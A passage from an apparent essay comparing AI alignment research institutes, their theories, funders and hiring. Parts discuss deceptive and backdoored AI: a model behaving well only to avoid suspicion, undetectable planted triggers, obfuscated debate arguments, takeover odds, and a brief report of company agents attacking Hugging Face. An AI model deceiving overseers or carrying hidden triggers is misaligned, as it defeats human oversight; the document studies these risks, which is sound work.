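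Later layers are harder because the numbers going into them are no longer exactly normal or independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a chosen order. Other researchers had already done this up to the second order.

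Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method can match sampling's accuracy in less time, by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem assumes that the neurons apply polynomial functions and that the user wants fairly high accuracy. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Comparing by number of operations slightly overstates the method's advantage, because a small share of its operations takes up most of its running time in the current code.

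The method did well on rare events. For a network with four hidden layers and enough computing for 5,695 samples, guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than that.

Wu and colleagues then used their estimates to train a small network to copy a larger random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the guarantees weaken as the network learns and stops being random. That would be a serious limitation, because developers care about trained networks.

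In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to everyone through a contest for better estimates on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes and admitted that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and unlimited help from AI, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The networks were 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 16 layers deep but four times as wide in the second, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement from AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest. Entries closed on 17 October.

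Some contestants did well by running inputs through the networks. In the first phase, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network and reported a score 4.2 times better than random sampling's. A second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined a method like ARC's, weighted at 75 percent, with sampling, weighted at 25 percent, and reported an error about a quarter below its baseline. These results suggest that sampling remains useful for deep networks, but they are contestants' own reports on public test networks and don't settle whether ARC was right about the best possible method.

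### What ARC cannot yet explain

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the center's whole plan. A program would monitor a model's training and record each new piece of structure. An estimator would use this record to predict how often the model will do something catastrophic. The developers could then train the model to lower that estimate without first having to see a catastrophe.

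Winer acknowledges that ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", although Hilton says its researchers can usually agree on whether a method counts. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle in general. ARC also doesn't know what form the advice about a network's structure should take. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

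Cryptography explains why the program would have to monitor the training. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. If a network's weights could hide its workings this way, studying the finished network might be hopeless.

Real inputs are a further difficulty. Analyzing a model's weights cannot show how often people ask for help with homework, so researchers have to count such requests. Winer thinks this is acceptable because the world, unlike the model, has not been through training that may have shaped it to look good to developers. ARC has done little work on real inputs so far.

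Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea meant to protect the diamond, is mostly on hold. Winer cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is what to align a model to once the tools exist.

### A former researcher's doubts and Christiano's odds

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC's site lists the posts in which he explained why. His greatest worry was about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually do, and the network contains no deeper reason. But if an explanation can include this as a brute fact, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one, and it would then fail to reveal a model that behaves well only to avoid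 suspicion.

Explaining too much could be just as bad. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A program that looks for the best explanation might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned, and never explain why the model behaves well. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search. He also said he had never fully understood what Christiano and Xu had in mind, though he had volunteered to write it up for the public.

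Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system, such as a program that plays chess, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from outside the system. It would prefer the simplest such facts, and "this model always behaves well" is a very complicated one, about as complicated as the model. Details without structure no longer need an explanation, because the estimator can calculate more of them when it has more time. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized but also, as Christiano concedes, more ambitious. ARC cannot yet explain even very small trained networks to its own standard.

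When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thought it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation, but gave less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and expected its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

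These figures are guesses, but they make it easier to hold ARC to account. Christiano also said that if the approach was going to fail, there was a good chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Resolution

Resolution works on several theories. Researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from the nonprofit Timaeus founded it in 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

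Resolution is federated. A handful of research directors each choose their own team's direction, culture and staff, and report to Irving. Resolution hopes this will preserve the focus and strong opinions of small groups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Irving listed the first research areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. Research on personas studies why a model's traits occur together. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise dictators.

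Debate, which Irving has worked on since 2018, is a form of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who could not settle the question alone. Suppose one system gives a false total for a list of a million numbers. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent challenges a wrong one in the same way. After about twenty rounds, the systems are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

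Debate can fail when the opponent doesn't know which half is wrong. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had not seen the problems. Some dishonest debaters won with long, plausible arguments containing a flaw that neither side could find, so the honest debater could only insist that something was wrong. If an argument has a hundred steps and the opponent has to guess which one is bad, it will usually guess wrong. Irving says there is still no good solution to these obfuscated arguments, and expects other forms of scalable oversight to run into them too. Current AI models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of debate, so experiments on them are a poor guide to how a superhuman debater would do. Irving thinks mathematical models can partly make up for this.

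Timaeus brought singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, to alignment. The theory concerns which solution a learner settles on when several fit the data about equally well. Suppose a model has one adjustable value, *w*, whose best setting is 0. If the error is *w*², any setting between −0.01 and 0.01 keeps it below 0.0001. If the error is *w*⁴, the range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1. Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this range shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. It is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴, whose range shrinks more slowly.

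After *n* examples, a learner that follows the rules of probability roughly prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has *L* = 0.10 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples and then switches to the complicated one. Developers who could measure these quantities might know when a model was about to change its way of solving a problem. But the formula describes an ideal learner, and the usual training algorithms resemble one only loosely. Resolution itself says that the theory may show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

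Resolution wants to be big partly so that its research areas can fill gaps in each other. For example, debate is useless if training never reaches the equilibrium where debaters argue honestly, and learning theory might show whether it can. A large organization can also spread the cost of security over many projects. That security is expensive, but companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an institute that lacks it.

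A portfolio of six independent areas, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have a 47 percent chance of at least one success. That chance would be lower if several areas could fail for the same reason, such as simple mathematical models leaving out something important about very large networks.

Resolution says it stays outside the AI companies because it thinks their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches and anyone who joins them will find it hard to resist more urgent work. It also wants to be free to "yell" if it finds only obstacles. Irving has since said that Resolution should publish obstacles as it finds them, the way complexity theorists do. Some of the most famous results in complexity theory show that whole families of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Irving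 admits that the companies, which do hardly any theory, may be right that experiments are enough.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety group to do so. RESI aims to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret codes. People used to invent a code, wait for someone to break it, and patch it. Cryptographers improved on this by first defining what makes a code secure and then looking for codes that met the definition.

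Goldwasser and Silvio Micali provided one of the best examples in 1982. In a common modern version of their definition, an attacker picks two messages of the same length, and someone tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt. The code is secure if no efficient attacker can guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. This rules out any public-key code that always encrypts a message in the same way, because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches. A secure public-key code therefore has to include randomness, and Goldwasser and Micali built one that does. They proved that anyone who can break it can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, so the guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

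Cryptographers also learn from impossibility proofs. In 2001 a group showed that no general method can scramble every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. They then turned to a weaker form of scrambling, the form that worries ARC. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains an AI model can plant a secret trigger in it that no efficient test of its answers will find.

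RESI also plans to study composition, or whether guarantees about individual parts still hold when the parts are combined into a larger system, which they often don't. For example, a one-time pad, which adds a random key to a message, is perfectly secure for one message. But if two messages use the same key, anyone who intercepts both can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which removes the key and reveals the difference between the original messages.

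RESI plans to host visiting researchers and run working groups on subjects such as verification, incentives and legal mechanisms, but it had not settled the groups' topics or leaders when it described these plans. It is unclear how far the comparison with cryptography holds. Goldwasser and Micali could define secrecy without referring to what the messages meant, but it is hard to define good behaviour for an AI system without saying what people want from it. RESI's answer is that definitions and mechanisms develop together, and that a failed attempt can show how to restate the problem. RESI may make more progress with narrower aims, such as checking that an AI system has done a calculation correctly. Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs, which do this and are closely related to debate.

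### Simplex and LawZero

Smaller groups work on single theories. Simplex studies what a network must represent internally to predict its data. In 2024 its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, and their colleagues trained a small language model on the output of a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the current state form a fractal pattern, and the researchers found the same pattern in the model's internal activity. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own, and use it to check other systems' actions.

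## Funding and independence compared

LawZero is one of the first 60 grantees of the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute started in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pay into the fund, so frontier AI companies are helping to finance a system meant to check their own. Alfred Cowles paid for most of the Cowles Commission's work, and the Air Force paid for most of early RAND's. Alignment institutes also rely on a few funders, some of which own part of the companies whose systems the institutes hope to make safe.

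### Coefficient Giving and Resolution

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder in AI safety and discloses that Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, but much of that went to global health and farm animals.

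Coefficient's exact share of alignment funding is hard to determine. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that AI safety grants total hundreds of millions of dollars a year and will soon pass $1 billion, but these totals also include policy and other work outside alignment. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is worth up to $160 million, a large part of the field's income even if Resolution spreads it over several years.

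Coefficient's grant to Resolution is worth up to $160 million, of which only $108 million is guaranteed. Resolution can pass a small part of it on to other researchers. Coefficient is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to add others once it has results. The grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. In 2016, the same funder reviewed MIRI's work at great length before giving it $500,000.

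Coefficient may have needed less time because Resolution's founders already had long records. The decision to fund RAND was also quick. General Arnold took a day to accept Douglas's offer to house it, and the money he promised was worth slightly more than Resolution's grant.

A shortage of grantmakers also makes big grants attractive, because one decision about Resolution takes less staff time than a hundred decisions about small teams. Hazell thinks that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), once conceded that a lack of staff had limited its technical safety grants, though it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

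The small teams also have less freedom than Resolution's research directors, who can choose their own topics. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals for about $40 million in technical AI safety funding, listed 21 research areas. It put a star beside the areas Open Philanthropy favoured and a dagger beside those where proposals had to meet a high standard.

### The Alignment Project

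The Alignment Project spreads its money much more thinly. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. Its fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by the time it announced these awards in the first half of 2026. The larger sum is about $36 million, a third of the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million each.

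The winners come from many fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total. The other backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, private foundations and Amazon's cloud business. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promises that its money will not affect which projects win, and will only pay for more of those that the fund's reviewers have already approved. It says it is paying outsiders because its own methods might not keep working as AI improves, in which case somebody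 should already have been trying different ones.

Pooling the money this way gives a company little chance to reward or punish a particular researcher, but the company can still decline to pay into the next round.

### Anthropic's share sale

Much larger sums may come from people and foundations that own parts of AI companies. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so its grants would come from the body that controls the company.

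Anthropic had completed its share sale by December 2026. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on 18 November and offered 980 million shares, and trading began the next day. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the shares sold to about 8.4 percent of the company, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Nearly all the proceeds went to Anthropic, but each of its seven founders sold about $280 million of stock. The first trade was at $111.50. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the shares had closed at $81.91 by 24 November, slightly below the offer price.

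Most of the charitable money had not started to move. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where it would come from:

- Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $69 billion at the 24 November price. The company has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
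- The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price. They can revoke these pledges, and may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

Staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, so some employees may already have cash to give.

It is unclear how much of this will go to alignment. Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other things, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. The fund is the biggest source of money Anthropic has legally committed, so this is bad news for independent institutes. Employees seem more likely to fund them, since some have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long supported AI safety.

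Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He made this projection when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares. If he is right and donors spend 1 percent of that money on alignment research, the field would get $400 million a year.

### Five institutes side by side

| | Main funder | Yearly budget in today's dollars | Length of commitment | Freedom to change topic |
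|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowles, 1939–48 | Alfred Cowles and his relatives | $0.4–0.6 million | Annual gifts, with a non-binding five-year promise in 1944 | High |
| RAND, 1948 | US Air Force | About $48 million | A few years' money at first, under an open-ended contract | High, if the work had some link to national security |
| MIRI, 2019–23 | Open Philanthropy and two cryptocurrency donors | $6–10 million | Usually one to three years | Very high |
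| ARC, 2021–26 | Various private donors | Probably a few million | Grant by grant | Very high |
| Resolution, 2026 | Coefficient Giving | About $36 million, if the guaranteed money lasts three years | No announced term | High, within alignment |

These figures are adjusted for consumer prices, and the ARC figure is only a guess based on its small staff. If Resolution spends its guaranteed money over three years, it will have about three-quarters of RAND's 1948 budget each year for at most about a third as many people. RAND's mathematics department got roughly $6 million a year in today's money. At Cowles's 1939 spending rate, $108 million would have lasted more than 150 years.

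Money was therefore not the main limit on theory at the older institutes. Alignment theorists need more money because Resolution wants to run experiments on neural networks and pay for AI systems to do mathematics, both of which use a lot of computing. The five institutes differ less in freedom than in money, since all of them could mostly choose their own problems. Cowles did so on the smallest budget and with some of the least secure funding.

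### Is it dangerous to have one patron?

An institute can lose its patron. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed a charitable fund that had promised about $160 million in grants by September 2022, many of them for AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received their money. ARC decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

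A patron can also lose interest. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animal welfare. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity in that field, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its staff sometimes find outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, and it asks other donors to fund them. Alignment has been one of the couple's priorities for about ten years, but they could stop supporting it too, even if its researchers do nothing wrong.

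At Cowles, insecure funding seems to have done more harm than interference by funders. Alfred Cowles hardly ever told his economists what to study, but Marschak lost people he had trained because contracts were short, and Koopmans turned to RAND because the commission had lost two other funders. Losing those funders probably changed the research more than anything Alfred Cowles asked for.

RAND did much of its best work while nearly all its money came from the Air Force, and it lost the Air Force's trust when it took on a second funder in the Pentagon. A single funder can therefore work well if it is steady. However, historians are much less likely to study an institute whose only funder left after two years, so the examples of Cowles and RAND make relying on a single funder look safer than it is.

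An institute with several patrons is less likely to lose all of them. If a patron has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that it will still be there after ten years is 35 percent. With three such patrons, the chance that at least one will still be there is 72 percent, provided that their reasons for leaving are unrelated. Three donors whose wealth is all in Anthropic stock would not meet this condition, because a crash in the stock could make them all stop giving at once.

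MIRI had several patrons. Its anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave more than all the Open Philanthropy grants described earlier combined, so Open Philanthropy's doubts could not have closed MIRI. But having several patrons did not keep the agent foundations team, which left in 2024 for reasons other than a lack of money.

Berger does not want Coefficient to dominate either. He told an audience in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that there was plenty of room for other funders.

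### Is money from the industry worse?

Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, which OpenAI called in after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient's main funder with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit from it personally. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

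Critics disagree about what such money does. Williams (2026), in the AI Frontiers article *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, fears that the money makes effective altruism too gentle with AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about twelve organizations that test AI models or study such tests. These organizations called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", although many of them share funders and board members and have close ties to the industry. But Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objects to groups that warn the public about AI. Both charges can be true only if the money makes people alarmed about AI in general but lenient towards Anthropic.

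There is at least one clear exception. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million in 2022, signed a statement against the company. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. (The center also started AI Frontiers, so these critics are not entirely independent of each other.)

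The most detailed criticism comes from Ngo (2026), a former employee of DeepMind and OpenAI. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers inside the companies did a great deal to speed up AI and told themselves it was for safety. Christiano, Irving and others at OpenAI developed ways to train language models on people's ratings of their answers. They saw this as a first step towards supervising stronger systems, but it also turned awkward text generators into useful products such as ChatGPT. Irving later helped persuade DeepMind to build large language models too.

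Ngo thinks alignment researchers reasoned badly because nearly any project can be argued to help on balance. A popular argument was that faster progress now would leave less room for a dangerous jump later. Researchers used it to defend better algorithms, more investment and more public attention, until almost no way to slow AI down was left. Social pressure made this worse. Ngo admits voting down a post critical of the field's relationship with the companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. Ngo now wants alignment researchers to become financially and socially independent of the existing field.

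Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo points out that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained on their feedback to a model over a hundred times as large that had learned only from examples. This is good evidence that training on feedback mattered, but it isn't evidence that other companies would have taken long to find the method. Ngo is also not certain that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

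All this happened to employees, who got their salaries, colleagues and reputations from the companies, so it supports Resolution's decision to stay outside more than it counts against taking a grant. But Christiano, who now runs ARC, and Irving, who runs Resolution, presumably still have friends at the companies. People also move in the other direction. In November 2025, Carlsmith, who had led a team that studied AI risk for Open Philanthropy, left to help design the character of Anthropic's models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). He showed the announcement to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it.

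Other industries provide better evidence about grants. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking. They found that 94 percent of the reviews by people with ties to tobacco companies concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The effect is usually smaller. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in 2017 that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them.

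Those were mostly matters of judgment, like deciding whether a company's model is safe to release. But readers can check a theorem's proof without knowing who paid for it. A sponsor could still influence which theorems people look for, or how readily they assume a theorem applies to real systems. Industry money is therefore a serious problem for evaluators and a milder one for theorists. Losing its only patron is probably a greater risk to a theory institute than taking industry money.

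RAND's experience with the Air Force fits this distinction. Its analysts advised the officers who paid them that the Air Force should give up bases and buy unfashionable bombers. But most of the analysts also accepted the Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, which supported bigger budgets for both RAND and the Air Force.

Alfred Cowles had a simpler relationship with the industry he studied, because he had given up his forecasting service before he paid anyone to study forecasting. He had no customers to lose over the results. An institute that sells donated Anthropic shares as soon as it gets them would be in a similar position, at least until it needs another gift. The Public Benefit Fund is more like the early RAND, because Anthropic owns it outright and Project RAND was once housed within Douglas Aircraft. RAND could afford to leave Douglas only with a loan from the Ford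 Foundation, which had no aircraft business.

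## Recruitment, training and workshops compared

Funders of alignment research can't easily spend all their money, partly because too few experienced researchers are available to start new teams, as Resolution acknowledges. Marschak faced a similar shortage at Cowles in 1943 and recruited people one at a time, by letter, over dinner and on Abraham Wald's advice. Alignment institutes also hire people they know, but many newcomers now arrive through fellowships that turn away nearly all their applicants.

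### Fellowships and courses

The largest fellowship is MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs each fellow with a mentor for about ten weeks. The T in its name used to stand for theory and now stands for transparency. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows housing, meals, $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. More than 80 percent of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists ARC, Redwood and LawZero among the organizations mentoring that summer's 120 fellows.

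According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for that summer and 126 (5.7 percent) got offers. The theory track had 687 applicants, of whom 36 got offers. But applicants could choose several tracks, and at least 17 of those 36 had also chosen the empirical one, so the number who went on to do theory may be much smaller. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, once put its acceptance rate at about 15 percent and said that even at that rate it was rejecting very proficient researchers. Many of them try again, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people in the 2026 pool who had applied before.

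MATS (2026) also checked how well it selects fellows, and found that the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A good score on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but had no relation to those ratings. These results make the selection look worse than it is, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. A test can screen out weak applicants without predicting ratings among those admitted. Even so, MATS can't tell much from an application about which of its fellows will do best.

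Some smaller programmes aim more directly at theorists. The PIBBSS fellowship, whose organizers now call themselves Principles of Intelligence, began in 2022 and is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in fields such as mathematics, physics, neuroscience and philosophy. PIBBSS planned to take about 20 fellows to Cape Town for three months from November 2026, at $3,000 a month.

Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a four-week course in London. The course has 20 one-day modules on subjects including learning theory, agent foundations and debate. Iliad says it has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, a better-known course for alignment engineers. Iliad chooses applicants by their estimated mathematical strength, and participants who do well can go on to a three-month fellowship. Iliad's *Announcing* says it looks for people who would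 do a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but doesn't require the degree.

ARC hires from the same three subjects. It usually invites a candidate to spend ten weeks as a visiting researcher and offers a job if both sides are happy. The first contact can be informal. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes how its author, who was trained in statistical physics, met ARC's Mike Winer at a workshop on AI and physics and later took him out for pizza. This led to a two-week visit to ARC, where the author worked on small problems that suited a physicist. Marschak recruited Klein in much the same way.

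### Where the fellows go

By its own count, MATS had 527 alumni in 2026. Of those who finished before 2025, 80 percent were working in AI safety or security.

The number who have joined the AI companies is less certain. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and the cohort with the most replies had 20 people. According to the analysis, 90 percent of them were at an AI safety organization and 70 percent at a "frontier lab", so at least 60 percent were counted in both groups. The survey was also voluntary, and people with good jobs were probably more likely to answer.

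Better figures exist for alumni who work on capabilities (making AI more powerful). In 2024 MATS knew of three who had finished before that winter's programme, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Someone at MATS has since said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. The share working for AI companies is probably well above one in nine, because those companies also employ many safety researchers.

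### Who will train the beginners?

Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, and says this would be unwelcome because healthy sciences have usually got many of their new ideas from contact between generations. It has asked for suggestions, such as posts for young researchers with their own agendas, and hopes that other institutes will do more of the training. However, an experienced researcher who joins Resolution may have to stop supervising beginners elsewhere.

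Other organizations have arrived at much the same policy. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They said a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so their organizations hired people who could work alone from the start. They relied mostly on the opinion of a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate. They gave little weight to references from professors, since every professor praises their students. Some thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

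Most of these organizations wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. But most of the technical ones expected that people who can start new programmes would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work. If they are right, beginners will lose many of the jobs where they have learned what makes a good research question.

Cowles and RAND hired much younger people. Herman Rubin worked at Cowles as a teenager, and few of RAND's permanent recruits were over 35. Nash was 21 when he proved his equilibrium theorem. Resolution might well hire someone like Nash, who needed little mentoring, but it would have trouble recognizing such a person before they had a proof like his.

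Many of the apprentices Marschak was sorry to lose went to universities, where they could teach what they had learned, so their departures probably helped econometrics.

The fellowships may soon produce more theorists than the institutes can employ. MATS is moving to three programmes a year. If each made as many offers to theory applicants as the summer 2026 programme did, MATS would make more than a hundred such offers a year, while Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff in total.

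### The way back to a university

A young economist or mathematician took little risk by joining Cowles or RAND. Many research associates at Cowles already taught part-time, and RAND's mathematicians published in the ordinary journals. Theodore Anderson went from Cowles to Columbia, Leonid Hurwicz to Minnesota and Arrow to Stanford. Dantzig left RAND for Berkeley in 1960, and Bellman became a professor at the University of Southern California in 1965. Even Klein, who left Michigan after a dispute over his politics, found a post at Oxford and then a chair at Pennsylvania.

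The institutes deserve only part of the credit for this. American colleges had about 2.4 million students in 1949 and 8 million twenty years later, so they needed many more professors.

Some alignment theorists can also return to academia, depending on what they have published. A theorem about random neural networks or computational complexity counts as research in an existing subject. Daniel Murfet, who gave up tenure in pure mathematics, has kept working on a theory that statisticians recognize. Winer was a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study while affiliated with ARC, and PIBBSS lists Oxford and Harvard among the places its 73 or more alumni have gone.

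Returning to a university is harder for people in agent foundations, because they have published much of their work as forum posts, which count for little with hiring committees. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, Abram Demski looked for grants, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has since moved to genetics. Returning is harder still for people who took a fellowship instead of a doctorate. Programmes that ignore degrees let in talented people whom universities would miss, but leave some of them without the qualification they would need to go back.

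Many alignment researchers would find it easier to join an AI company than a university, and the company will usually pay far more. Theorists who join one might affect how it trains its models, and no theory institute has yet influenced training at the largest scale. But they may not be free to publish, so their ideas would probably spread less than those of Marschak's apprentices did.

### The offer that Resolution withdrew

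Tenure also lets professors hold unpopular opinions without losing their jobs. In 2026 Resolution offered Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI employee who has criticized the field's ties to AI companies, a post in agent foundations, then withdrew it because of his public political views.

By Ngo's account, he accepted the offer and soon afterwards told Jesse Hoogland, one of Resolution's founders, about a political reading course he ran. Ngo suggested holding the next round before he started work, so nobody would connect it with Resolution. The readings were varied, but their subjects included racial differences in IQ, "anti-white racism" and the "feminization of academia". Hoogland and Murfet told him they wanted to rescind the offer. In a later conversation, Geoffrey Irving, who runs Resolution, was more concerned about Ngo's Twitter posts. Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment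 and worried that such posts would put them off.

Ngo gives Resolution credit for making the offer when it knew he was controversial. But he thinks a research institute's leaders have a duty to protect free inquiry, and that decisions like this one frighten younger researchers who have less money than he does. He also now expects Resolution to be a worse place for open-ended thinking. He believes the same principles govern minds, companies and societies, so evidence from politics and sociology can improve technical work on alignment. He worries that Resolution will become the centre of principled alignment research while discouraging unusual ideas, and he no longer recommends working there.

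According to Ngo, Irving answered that he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing posts. Readers of Ngo's account disagreed about the decision. Some argued that a colleague with his views would drive away good people, and that hiring academics from outside the field was itself a way to get more varied ideas. Others had little sympathy for his politics but thought an institute doing original work should be able to tolerate him.

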